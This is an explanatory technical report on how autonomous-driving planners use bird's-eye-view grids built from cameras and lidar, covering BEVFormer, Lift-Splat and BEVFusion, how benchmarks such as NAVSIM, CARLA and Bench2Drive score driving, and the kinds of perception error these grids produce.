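# Bird's-eye-view scene representations in driving planners, and how perception errors affect driving safety

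## What a driving planner needs to know and how its driving is scored

A self-driving car uses camera images, and often radar and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), to control its steering, throttle and brake. The planner is the component that outputs the car's intended path and speed for the next few seconds. Many current systems give the planner a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a top-down grid that moves with the car, in which each cell describes one patch of road and what is on it. A neural network fills in the grid from the sensor data and makes mistakes, such as leaving out a pedestrian or placing a lorry a metre from its true position. A plan that would be safe if the grid were correct can then cause a crash.

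### From sensors to a path

Most planners output a trajectory, which is a list of future positions at fixed time steps. A separate controller works out the throttle, brake and steering needed to follow it. Early learned systems instead predicted a steering angle directly from a front camera image. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that trajectories have largely replaced this approach because a program can check a path for collisions, road departures and discomfort before the car follows it. A steering command alone is harder to judge because its effect depends on the car's current motion.

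To choose a path, the planner needs the positions, sizes, headings and speeds of nearby road users, along with the lanes, crossings, traffic lights and speed limit. It also needs a route, given as either a command (left, straight, right) or a target point some way ahead. Most planners also receive the car's own speed, acceleration and steering as numbers, called the ego status.

In a modular system, engineers build perception, prediction and planning separately, and each part passes a defined output to the next. Perception typically describes every object as a box with a position, size, heading, speed and class. Prediction estimates where the boxes will be over the next few seconds, and the planner finds a path around them. After a crash, an investigator can check the boxes to see whether a cyclist was missing or the planner chose a bad path around one who was there. However, engineers tune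 the detector to produce accurate boxes, a goal that Guan and colleagues consider only weakly related to good planning. The planner also cannot recover anything the boxes leave out, such as a half-hidden child whom the detector scored just below its reporting threshold.

An end-to-end system is one network that engineers train from sensor data to planned path, so training adjusts the perception layers as well to reduce errors in the path. Such a network can still produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD and VAD, two 2023 designs often used for comparison, both build BEV features (the learned vectors stored in the cells of a BEV grid) and decode road users and map elements from them as part of planning a path. In their survey, Guan and colleagues still class such networks as end-to-end because the parts share the final driving objective. They also note that it is harder to tell which part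 failed when a unified network drives badly, and that joint training can produce a planner that relies on ego status and makes little use of the images.

### The view from above

A planner needs lengths on the ground, such as braking distances and lane widths, but a camera image does not preserve them. A car 50 metres away appears a fifth as wide as the same car at 10 metres, and two cars that appear to touch in the image may be 30 metres apart on the road. On a BEV grid, every cell covers the same area of ground. With half-metre cells, a car four and a half metres long is about nine cells long wherever it is, and a six-cell gap is three metres whether it is beside the planner's own car or far ahead. A planner can lay a candidate path over the grid and check whether it overlaps other objects.

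The grid also gives several cameras one shared frame. A bus that straddles the edge between the front and side cameras appears as two partial buses in the images but as one bus on the grid. Lanes, maps and lidar readings fit into the same frame. Guan and colleagues note two drawbacks, the computation a dense grid requires and the fact that a network can inherit the limits of its training labels. A more basic difficulty is that an ordinary camera does not measure distance, so the network has to infer how far away each thing is before assigning it to a cell.

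### Ground-truth input

Researchers often remove perception from the problem by giving a planner ground-truth input, also called privileged input. This consists of the true positions, speeds and map, taken from a simulator or from human labels, and a deployed car does not have it. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a benchmark for planners of this kind, supplies the state and history of the surrounding road users, static objects, lanes, crossings, traffic-light states, speed limits and the route. Perception errors therefore cannot cause a planner's crashes in this benchmark.

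Planners differ in how much of the simulator's true state they receive, and this affects what their scores mean. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on a top-down map drawn from that true state, in effect a BEV grid without errors. They compared it with planners including PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written driving rules and also reads from the simulator which type of hazard is about to appear and with what settings. No existing perception system outputs that information, so PDM-Lite's results probably overstate what perfect perception alone would achieve.

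### Tests on recorded driving

An open-loop test scores a planned path against a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its next input reflects that new position, and it has to recover.

The standard recording for open-loop tests is nuScenes: 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each from a car with six cameras, of which, by the count in *CLEAR* (2026), 700 are for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Two measures dominate. Path error, which papers usually call L2 error or average displacement error, is the mean distance in metres between the planned positions and the positions the human driver actually reached at the same moments:

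path error = average over time steps t of √((x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²)

Here (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) is the planned position and (xₜ, yₜ) is the recorded position. Collision rate is the share of planned paths on which the car's outline would overlap a recorded road user.

Both measures have obvious gaps. If the human driver waited behind a parked van and the planner goes safely round it, the planner gets a large path error for a good decision. A plan that passes half a metre closer to a cyclist than the human did gets a small one. Scores are also hard to compare across papers. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) lists differences in how research groups average over time, which objects they filter out, which frames they mask and how fine a grid they use to check for collisions. In about 75% of nuScenes, the car only has to continue straight ahead, which is one reason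 many researchers doubt that open-loop scores predict how well a planner drives.

nuPlan, a much larger set of real recordings, comes with its own simulator and so allows closed-loop tests. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react by a simple car-following formula that keeps them in lane. The simulator moves boxes on a map and produces no camera images, however, so it suits planners with ground-truth input and rules out end-to-end systems.

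NAVSIM was the response to that gap. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test on real camera and lidar data, drawn from the nuPlan recordings, in which the planner produces one four-second trajectory per scene and never gets to revise it. A simple vehicle model then follows the trajectory while everyone else replays the recording. This is still an open-loop test, since the planner never receives the consequences of its plan, but the score depends on what would have happened to the car and no longer on its distance from the human's path. The PDM score (after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that ranks its own options in the same way) runs from 0 to 1:

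PDM score = collision × road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision term is 0 if the car causes a crash with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a single static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. The road term drops to 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. Time to collision is 1 only if, at every step, the car could hold its speed and heading for more than 0.9 seconds without hitting anything. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a fraction of the distance a safe reference planner covers. Comfort depends on whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits based on human driving. A path that makes 80% of the reference progress and passes every other check scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the same path fails the time-to-collision check, it scores 0.50, and if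 the car causes a crash with a cyclist, it scores 0.

NAVSIM also leaves out easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a policy that holds the car's speed and heading constant scored 79%, while human drivers scored 91%. The filter removes scenes that this policy handles well, and scenes where the human's own path scored badly, often because of faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the policy scored 22% and the humans 95%. The original score ignores red lights because the recorded light states produced false violations for human drivers. A second version, the extended PDM score, adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the extended score waives a penalty where the human driver broke the same rule.

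### Tests in a simulator

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that renders camera images and simulates the other sensors, so an end-to-end system can drive in it. Its founding paper, *CARLA* (2017), argues for simulation on safety grounds, using the example of a child running into the road, which nobody can stage with a real car. Because the images are synthetic, results may not carry over to real cameras.

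CARLA's public leaderboard runs each system along fixed routes with staged hazards. Each route gets a driving score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The middle column below lists the penalties from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. The right-hand column lists the coefficients from the newer *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, which combines them differently.

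| Infraction | Version 2.0 (multiply by) | Version 2.1 (coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Under version 2.0, a car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that drives faultlessly for 42% of the route and then stops permanently for an obstacle that isn't there also scores 42, because the simulator ends a route after 180 seconds without action and keeps the partial result. A perception error that causes a crash can therefore produce the same driving score as one that causes a needless stop, and only the separate infraction counts distinguish them.

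When CARLA changed its scoring rules in March 2025, it explained that teams had learned they could score higher by stopping partway through a route than by finishing it, because penalties were multiplied. Under version 2.0, a car that hits one vehicle in every quarter of a route has 18 points at the halfway mark and only 13 at the end. Version 2.1 divides the completed percentage by one plus the sum of the penalty coefficients, which gives the same car 21 points at halfway and 26 at the end. The score of the car with one collision and one red-light violation rises from 42 to 47.6 with no change in its driving, and CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions. Longest6 v2 and Bench2Drive, two test sets that recur in planning research, use the multiplied penalties.

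Longest6 v2 has 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long. Jaeger and colleagues, who converted it from an older benchmark, count 5 to 21 staged hazards per route, with background traffic driving at up to 80 km/h. A few mistakes on such a route are enough to lose most of the score, and results vary from run to run, so Jaeger and colleagues averaged most of their experiments over five separately trained copies of the planner, with three test runs of each.

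Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with a single hazard. They cover 44 types of situation, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian stepping out, in five places each. In *Bench2Drive*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) justify the short routes by comparing three runs that each complete 90% of a route but run no, one or two red lights. The runs score 90, 63 and 44.1, a spread that makes planners hard to rank. Penalties accumulate much further on the official CARLA 2.0 validation routes, which average 12.4 km according to *PlanT 2.0* (2025).

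Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes a car finishes in time and without a disqualifying infraction. In practice, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), a route succeeds only if its driving score is 100. The route that scored 42 therefore fails, as does a route with a single missed stop sign, which scores 80. CARLA 2.0 multiplies the driving score by a penalty for falling behind the surrounding traffic, while Bench2Drive's protocol measures speed separately as efficiency and relaxes the time limit. Wang and colleagues cite one planner, Hydra-NeXt, that scores 65.89 by CARLA's rules and 73.86 by Bench2Drive's, so an eight-point gap between two papers may come from different scoring rules.

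The controller can account for an even larger gap. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the planner's steering and aims at the next target point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. They switched this override off and reran UniAD and VAD on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its success rate from 30% to zero, while VAD's driving score barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). A dummy that ignored every sensor, held 5 metres per second and steered towards the target point scored 48.57 under the default rules. With only ten routes, a single route changes the success rate by ten points, but a fall as large as UniAD's is unlikely to be chance. The override can also hide perception errors. If a faulty grid shifts the road to one side and the planner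 follows it, the controller may steer the car back towards the route, and the driving score won't reflect the mistake.

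## How camera images become a bird's-eye-view grid

A camera does not measure distance, so a network that fills a BEV grid from images needs a way to match image patches to patches of road. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods by whether they work from image to grid or from grid to image. Some networks estimate how far away each image patch is and project its features into the grid. Others start from a grid cell, calculate where that patch of road would appear in each image, and fetch the features there.

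*BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fetches image features for each grid cell instead of using estimated depth to project them onto the grid, because errors in that depth would carry through to the finished grid. UniAD, VAD and several planners from 2026 build their grids the same way.

### From a grid cell to the cameras

BEVFormer starts with six photographs taken at the same moment by cameras around the car. A standard image network turns each photograph into feature maps, which are much smaller grids of vectors that each summarise one patch of the picture. For a photograph of 1600 by 900 pixels, the finest map has about 100 by 56 vectors, one for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and each vector has 256 numbers.

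The BEV grid has 200 × 200 cells. Each cell covers 0.512 m × 0.512 m, so the grid extends 51.2 metres from the car in every direction. Every cell has a query, a vector of 256 numbers that the network learns in training and that is the same at the start of every scene. The network updates the query with what it finds in the images, and the updated vector becomes the cell's BEV features. To find the right part of an image, it first converts the cell's index (x, y) into metres:

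x′ = (x − W/2) × s

y′ = (y − H/2) × s

W and H are the numbers of cells along the two sides of the grid, and s is the cell size. If the first axis points forward and the second to the left, cell (140, 104) is 40 × 0.512 = 20.48 metres ahead of the car and 4 × 0.512 = 2.05 metres to its left.

That gives a spot on a flat plane, but a pedestrian or a lorry has height. BEVFormer therefore raises each cell into a column of four points at preset heights between −5 and 3 metres. Evenly spaced with both ends included, the heights are −5, −2.33, 0.33 and 3 metres. The network then projects each point into each camera:

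zᵢⱼ × [xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ, 1]ᵀ = Tᵢ × [x′, y′, z′ⱼ, 1]ᵀ

Here z′ⱼ is the height of point j, and Tᵢ is a 3 × 4 matrix that describes the position, direction and lens of camera i. Engineers obtain Tᵢ by calibrating the camera. The point would appear at pixel (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ), and zᵢⱼ is its depth in front of the camera.

An illustrative camera faces straight ahead from the origin, with a focal length of 1,250 pixels and its image centre at column 800, row 450. The points for cell (140, 104) all fall on image column 800 − 1,250 × 2.048/20.48 = 675, but their rows depend on height, as the middle column of this table shows. Cell (180, 108) is twice as far away in the same direction, so its points also fall on image column 675. The table's right-hand column gives their rows.

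| Height of point | Row for the cell 20.48 m ahead | Row for the cell 40.96 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 267 | 358 |
| 0.33 m | 430 | 440 |
| −2.33 m | 592 | 521 |
| −5.00 m | 755 | 603 |

Most cells appear in only one or two of the six cameras, and the network ignores the others for that cell.

### Sampling the image features

In ordinary attention, the network would compare each cell's query with every patch of every image. With 40,000 cells and about 34,000 patches on the finest maps alone, that is more than a billion comparisons. BEVFormer uses deformable attention, which looks at a few places near a reference point p:

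DeformAttn(q, p, x) = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W′ᵢ x(p + Δpᵢⱼ)

The query is q and the feature map is x. The index i counts attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation with their own learned matrices Wᵢ and W′ᵢ, and j counts sampling points. For each sampling point, the network predicts an offset Δpᵢⱼ and a weight Aᵢⱼ for the feature sampled there. The weights within a head add up to 1. The offsets let a sample land on a car's wheel or roof even if the projected point does not.

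Spatial cross-attention applies this operation to every projected point of a cell:

SCA(Q_p, F_t) = (1/|V_hit|) × Σ_{i ∈ V_hit} Σ_{j=1..N_ref} DeformAttn(Q_p, P(p, i, j), F_tⁱ)

In this formula, i is the camera index, Q_p is the query of cell p, F_tⁱ holds the features from camera i at time t, and P(p, i, j) is the pixel position from the projection step. N_ref is the number of heights (four), and V_hit is the set of cameras in which at least one of the cell's points appears. The network sums the results over the four heights and averages them over the cameras in V_hit. Each head takes four samples around each point, so if all four of a cell's points appear in one camera, each head samples 16 locations in that camera's image.

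The projection does not determine how far away an object is. In the table, the points at a height of 0.33 metres are only 10 rows apart, less than one 16-pixel patch. If a van stands 20 metres ahead, the cell behind it at 41 metres therefore receives nearly the same features as the van's own cell. The network has to use other clues, such as where the tyres meet the road, to decide which cell is occupied. *A Spatiotemporal Approach to Tri-Perspective Representation for 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2024) shows this problem in a related network, where features form streaks along the camera's line of sight and the network reports nonexistent objects along them.

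### Adding the previous grid

A single set of camera images does not show how fast anything is moving, so BEVFormer keeps the BEV features from the previous moment and combines them with the current queries before it samples the images. At 10 metres per second, with half a second between frames, the car travels 5 metres, or nearly ten cells. Before combining the features, the network therefore realigns the old grid so that each cell covers the same patch of road in both grids.

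A parked car then occupies the same cells in both grids, but a moving one does not. A van that drove 5 metres in that half second is about ten cells from where the old grid has it. The network doesn't know in advance how far each object has moved, so it uses deformable attention again:

TSA(Q_p, {Q, B′ₜ₋₁}) = Σ_{V ∈ {Q, B′ₜ₋₁}} DeformAttn(Q_p, p, V)

Q is the set of current queries and B′ₜ₋₁ is the realigned old grid. The network predicts the sampling offsets from both, so it can sample the old grid where the van used to be, some distance from cell p. The first frame of a drive has no old grid, so the network uses the current queries in its place.

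Each of BEVFormer's six layers consists of this temporal step, the spatial cross-attention and a small network applied to each cell. In training, Li and colleagues ran the network on four frames from the past two seconds in order and updated the weights using only the last one. In use, the network stores only the previous grid, which already includes information from the grid before it, so an object can still influence the features after it disappears from view.

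BEVFormer v2, a successor, limits this memory. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a version that builds a separate grid for each of eight frames over 3.5 seconds and merges them with convolutions, so anything the cameras last saw four seconds ago does not affect the merged grid.

### Detection results from 2022

Li and colleagues measured BEVFormer with the nuScenes Detection Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

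nuScenes Detection Score = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

Mean average precision (mAP) reflects how many of the real objects the detector finds and how many of its reported objects are real. A reported box matches a real object if their centres are close enough on the ground. The sum covers five average errors, in position, size, heading, speed and attribute (for example, whether a vehicle is parked or moving). The table compares BEVFormer with a version that has no temporal step, on the nuScenes validation scenes.

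| Measure | Without previous grid | With previous grid |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.448 | 0.517 |
| Mean average precision | 0.375 | 0.416 |
| Position error (m) | 0.725 | 0.673 |
| Speed error (m/s) | 0.802 | 0.394 |
| Heading error (radians) | 0.391 | 0.372 |
| Size error | 0.272 | 0.274 |
| Attribute error | 0.200 | 0.198 |

The speed error halved, which by the formula accounts for 0.041 of the 0.069 gain in the overall score. Over three seconds, an error of 0.8 metres per second misplaces a vehicle by 2.4 metres, and an error of 0.39 misplaces it by about 1.2 metres. Most of the improvement came from adding a single earlier frame. Training with two frames cut the speed error to 0.467, while adding a fifth frame lowered it only from 0.394 to 0.387. Two older camera detectors in the same comparison had speed errors of 1.29 and 1.27 metres per second, and under the formula,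 speed errors above 1 add nothing to the score.

The previous grid also helped BEVFormer detect hidden objects. Among objects less than 40% visible, the share it found was more than six percentage points higher than for the version without the temporal step. In one scene, it detected two buses, hidden behind boards, that the other version missed.

On the nuScenes test scenes, BEVFormer's best version scored 0.569, against 0.479 for DETR3D, until then the best camera detector. That matched SSN, an older lidar detector, but the newer lidar detector CenterPoint scored 0.655. BEVFormer was slow, running at 1.7 frames per second on a V100 graphics processor. The image network took 391 milliseconds per frame, and the conversion to a BEV grid took 130. A reduced version with a 100 × 100 grid and a single layer cut the conversion to 7 milliseconds and scored 0.478 on the validation scenes, but it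 still ran at only 2.3 frames per second because of the image network.

### Pushing features out from the image

Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, worked in the other direction. Their network predicts two things for each image patch, a feature vector c and a set of probabilities α over possible depths, in one-metre steps from 4 to 45 metres. It places a copy of the features at every depth along the patch's line of sight and scales each copy by its probability:

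c_d = α_d × c

In the "lift" step, the network copies each image patch's features to a range of possible distances and weights each copy by the probability of that distance. If it gives a patch on a parked car a probability of 0.7 at 20 metres, 0.2 at 21 and 0.1 at 22, the copy at 20 metres gets 70% of the weight. When the depth is unclear, the weight spreads along the whole line of sight. In the "splat" step, the network uses the camera calibration to find the grid cell below each copy and adds up the features in each cell, whatever their height. The result is a 200 × 200 grid with half-metre cells. Philion and Fidler also planned paths directly on this grid, the "shoot" in the title "Lift, Splat, Shoot".

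Pushing and fetching have different weaknesses. Lines of sight from neighbouring patches move apart with distance, so pushing gives nearby cells many features and distant cells few or none. BEVFormer, which fetches, fills every cell that a camera sees, but without an explicit depth estimate it can put features in the wrong cells. Fetching can also use a lot of memory. In *FlashBEV*, Yokokawa and Kasahara (2026) found that a standard program that samples every height in full needs nearly 2 GB for a 200 × 200 grid with eight heights, and more with each added height. They avoided this by having the processor add up each cell's samples as it goes, without storing them.

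Li and colleagues put a strengthened version of the Lift-Splat method into their own system, BEVFormer, and left the rest unchanged. The modified system scored 0.397, against 0.448 for BEVFormer without the temporal step. That gap probably overstates the advantage of fetching. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists a test score of 0.569 for BEVDet4D, a descendant of Lift-Splat-Shoot that also uses earlier frames. This equals BEVFormer's best score, but BEVDet4D's figure includes test-time augmentation, in which the detector combines its outputs for several altered copies of each input, so the two scores are not strictly comparable either.

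### Combining cameras and lidar

BEVFusion uses the Lift-Splat method for its cameras and adds lidar, which measures distance directly but returns few points. A common earlier approach was to attach camera features to the lidar points. With a 32-beam lidar, only about 5% of the camera features have a matching point, and the system discards the rest. Liu and colleagues instead put each sensor's features into a separate BEV grid. They flatten the lidar features along the height axis, use predicted depth to place the camera features, and join the two grids cell by cell. Errors in predicted depth can leave the grids slightly misaligned, so a convolutional network then combines neighbouring cells to compensate.

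Converting the camera images involves about two million feature copies per frame. Sorting these into cells and adding them up originally took more than 500 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the adding. Liu and colleagues cut the adding to 2 milliseconds with a graphics processor routine that sums the cells in parallel. Because the cameras are fixed to the car, the team could also work out in advance which cell each copy falls into, which cut the sorting from 17 milliseconds to 4. The whole conversion then took 12 milliseconds.

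On the nuScenes validation scenes, BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, had a nuScenes Detection Score of 0.714, against 0.668 for CenterPoint with lidar alone. Liu and colleagues also scored map areas by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area that either covers. Averaged over six map classes, cameras alone reached 56.6%, CenterPoint's lidar features 48.6% and BEVFusion 62.7%. For stop lines the figures were 47.4%, 36.5% and 52.0%. Lidar is much better than cameras at locating vehicles, but worse at finding stop lines, which are paint on a flat surface.

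### What the cells contain

Some BEV grids have channels with fixed meanings, so a person can look at the grid and see what it shows. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six channels, one each for the route, the drivable area and the lane boundaries, and three for the state of the traffic lights at different times. The channels of BEV features have no such labels. None of BEVFormer's 256 channels stands for "car", and what each one means depends on what the network had to predict in training. *BEVTraj* (2025) shows individual channels from a grid built with cameras and lidar. Some mostly follow the shapes of obstacles and boundaries, while others respond to broader context.

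Researchers can test what the features contain by training a simple model to extract it. *BEVLM* (Monninger, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used UniAD's BEV features to answer questions about whether particular objects were present, such as a moving car to the front left. Always giving the most common answer was right 78.2% of the time. A linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of the features, was right 88.7% of the time, and UniAD's own object detector 92.8%. A language model with eight billion parameters, trained to answer from the same features, reached 95.3%. This suggests that the cells hold some information that the detector does not pass on, although the detector was better on traffic cones (99.0% against 94.0%) and barriers.

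### Turning features into boxes, lines and occupancy

A decoding head is a small network that turns BEV features into a readable output. BEVFormer's detection head starts with 900 object queries, each of which can become one box. For each query, it gathers features from the grid and predicts ten numbers: length, width and height, the three coordinates of the centre, the sine and cosine of the heading, and the speed along each ground axis. The head keeps the 300 boxes with the highest confidence. It predicts speed from the features of a single grid, so the information carried over from the previous grid is important. BEVFusion's detection head instead predicts a heat map of likely object centres for each class.

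For the map, BEVFormer uses one learned query per class, such as road or lane, to mark the cells that belong to that class. BEVFusion makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class because a cell can belong to more than one, such as pedestrian crossing and drivable area. VAD outputs lanes and boundaries as vectors, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe as a replacement for UniAD's cell-by-cell scene that needs less computation.

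An occupancy head predicts whether something stands in each cell. The planner in *BEVCast* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has cells of two sizes, and the training targets for its occupancy head mark a cell as occupied if its centre lies inside a labelled vehicle or pedestrian box. Other networks predict occupancy in three dimensions. According to *COTR* (2023), most of them start from BEV features and expand them along the height axis.

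Several heads can share one grid, but their tasks benefit from different features. When Li and colleagues trained detection and mapping together rather than separately, the nuScenes Detection Score rose slightly, from 0.517 to 0.520, but overlap fell from 80.1% to 77.5% for the road and from 25.7% to 23.9% for lanes.

### What the grid leaves out

Each grid cell has one feature vector for everything above its patch of road. The box head can still estimate an object's height because it is trained to, but a box only crudely describes the shape of a crane arm or a half-raised barrier. *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024), a review, concludes that a single top-down plane cannot describe fine three-dimensional structure. *Tri-Perspective View for Vision-Based 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2023) adds a side plane and a front plane, so each point in space gets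 features from all three planes.

The grid also covers only a limited distance around the car. The table shows how far ahead four grids extend and how long a car at 108 km/h takes to cover that distance. The last row is for the version of BEVFusion described in *BEVFusion for Autoware*, from the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software.

| Grid | Cells | Cell size | Range ahead | Time to reach the edge |
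|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 200 × 200 | 0.5 m | 50 m | 1.7 s |
| BEVFormer | 200 × 200 | 0.512 m | 51.2 m | 1.7 s |
| *AutoE2E* | 300 × 200 | 0.6 m | 120 m | 4.0 s |
| BEVFusion for Autoware | 180 × 180 | 1.36 m | 122.4 m | 4.1 s |

At motorway speed, a three-second plan therefore extends well past the edge of BEVFormer's grid. Doubling a square grid's range at the same cell size takes four times as many cells, and the extra cells don't add detail that the images lack. With the illustrative camera above, a person half a metre wide at 50 metres is about 12 pixels across, which is narrower than one patch on the finest feature map.

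Signs have the same problem. A speed-limit sign 60 centimetres wide is about 19 pixels across at 40 metres, so its digits must be encoded in little more than one feature vector. Training does not reward the network for preserving them either, because the ten object classes in nuScenes include no signs or traffic lights, and BEVFormer's map classes cover only the road surface. The features may still encode a traffic light's colour, but the training objective does not require it. The light may also hang above the highest of the four sampling points. The map given to AutoE2E's planner marks the positions of traffic lights but not their colours.

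*Estimation of Appearance and Occupancy Information in Birds Eye View* (2022) notes that an occupancy grid records an object's shape and position but not its appearance. A stationary vehicle with its hazard lights on therefore looks the same in the grid as any other stationary vehicle. Monninger and colleagues attribute this gap in BEV features to training labels that mostly describe geometry. They retrained the encoder, which builds the grid, to help a language model answer safety-related questions about driving scenes. They also kept the object-detection task to preserve the grid's geometry. In closed-loop tests of dangerous situations, the new features raised the safety scores of UniAD and VAD by up to 28.2%.

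### Use in 2025 and 2026

BEVFormer has moved from research into shared software. Autoware Foundation's *From BEVDet to BEVFormer* (2025) reports that the company MulticoreWare added BEVFormer and BEVDet, a Lift-Splat detector, to Autoware's perception software. NVIDIA hosts a ready-to-run version of BEVFormer, which its *BEVFormer Model Overview* presents as an example deployment. Autoware's BEVFusion detects only five classes (cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians), and its combined camera and lidar mode is not yet fully integrated.

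Researchers also use the encoder as a ready-made component. AutoE2E keeps a pretrained BEVFormer v2 encoder fixed, so only 1.45 million of its 79.9 million parameters change in training. *BeLLA* (2025) connects a fixed BEVFormer to a language model that answers questions about driving scenes. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) built their planner on a BEVFormer-style encoder with a 100 × 100 grid. The planner reached a 72.7% success rate on Bench2Drive. The team trained the encoder to detect objects but dropped the other perception tasks, which had not clearly improved the driving.

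Other groups are trying to avoid the computation a full grid requires. In nuScenes, the car's path over the next three seconds crosses on average only 5 of the 625 four-metre cells in BEVCast's coarse grid. BEVCast therefore predicts which cells the car is likely to cross and divides only those into one-metre cells. It processed 28% as many queries as a full one-metre grid, and its path error was slightly lower, at 1.08 metres against 1.15.

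Que, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving*, built a planner with no BEV grid. It reads the camera features through 32 queries and has 42.9 million parameters. ResWorld, a comparable planner that uses a grid, has 80.8 million, of which 48.5 million are in the depth network and BEV encoder. The planner without a grid had a path error of 0.296 metres on nuScenes, against ResWorld's 0.302. This is weak evidence that a planner can do without a grid, because both planners receive the ego status, which is enough by itself to predict the path fairly well on nuScenes.

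## What goes wrong in the grid, and by how much

The table lists the main kinds of error in a BEV grid. Most come from the camera images, and a few from the design of the grid.

| Error | Example | Usual causes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong distance | A lorry 40 m ahead appears at 37 m | Depth ambiguity, calibration drift |
| Duplicate | One cyclist appears at both 20 m and 24 m, in the same direction | Depth ambiguity |
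| Missed detection | The grid shows empty road where a pedestrian stands between parked cars | Occlusion, distance, darkness, camera failure, rare object types |
| False detection | The grid shows a car on an empty road | Depth ambiguity, outdated features, damaged images |
| Wrong speed or heading | A parked car appears to be pulling out | Little evidence of motion, distant objects |
| Misplaced road edge | The kerb appears half a metre too far left | Coarse cells, calibration drift, parked cars that hide the kerb |
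| Smearing | A moving van leaves a trail in the cells behind it | Poor alignment with the previous grid |
| Loss beyond range | A queue 60 m ahead is absent | BEVFormer's grid ends at 51.2 m |

Errors often occur in groups. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) point out in *EMPERROR* that a detector's mistakes depend on where objects are relative to the car, the road and each other. For example, if a front camera has tilted slightly, the detected positions of every vehicle in the queue ahead may shift the same way.

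### Distance errors

A camera records how large an object looks, and a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. If the object's true height is known, its distance follows from similar triangles:

Z = fH/h

Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, H the object's true height and h its height in the image in pixels. An error of Δh pixels in the image height changes the distance by about

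ΔZ ≈ Z²Δh/(fH)

The table uses a focal length of 1,266 pixels and a car 1.5 metres tall. Its last column shows how far the car's estimated position shifts sideways if its position in the image is one pixel off, which is Z/f.

| Distance | Height in the image | Distance error from one pixel | Sideways error from one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 190 pixels | 0.05 m | 0.01 m |
| 20 m | 95 pixels | 0.21 m | 0.02 m |
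| 40 m | 47 pixels | 0.84 m | 0.03 m |
| 80 m | 24 pixels | 3.37 m | 0.06 m |

When a car is twice as far away, the sideways error doubles but the distance error quadruples, so a camera system tends to place far-off cars in the right direction but at the wrong distance. At 40 metres, a one-pixel error shifts the estimated distance by more than one and a half of BEVFormer's cells.

The car's true height is uncertain too. If a car 40 metres away is 1.6 metres tall but the calculation uses 1.5 metres, the car appears to be 37.5 metres away. *OBMO* (2022), a paper on single-camera detection, estimates that a size error of about a centimetre produces a distance error of about 1%.

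These figures illustrate camera geometry. BEVFormer learns from labelled scenes which cells to fill instead of computing Z = fH/h, but a distant car still covers only a few image patches.

### Duplicates along the line of sight

BEVFormer's cells along the same line of sight sample nearly the same image features, so one van can leave evidence in several of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Depth into Transformer-based 3D Object Detection*, found that this causes large position errors and repeated boxes along that line. They trained a small network to estimate the depth of each image patch, added that depth to the image features, and gave each cell's query its own depth. During training, they also took BEV features from the wrong places along the line to each real object and penalised the network for detecting anything there. The two changes raised BEVFormer's nuScenes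 Detection Score on the validation scenes from 0.517 to 0.545.

Some detectors skip the grid and match object queries directly with image features, but they also place false boxes along the line of sight to real objects. *Ray Denoising* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in one of them, StreamPETR. Using the true object positions to delete every such box raised mean average precision by 5.4 points. A car doesn't have those positions, but the paper's training method, which doesn't need them on the road, gained 1.9 points.

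The usual filter for duplicate boxes misses many of them. When two boxes overlap strongly, it deletes the one with the lower confidence score, but two boxes placed two metres apart for the same pedestrian do not overlap.
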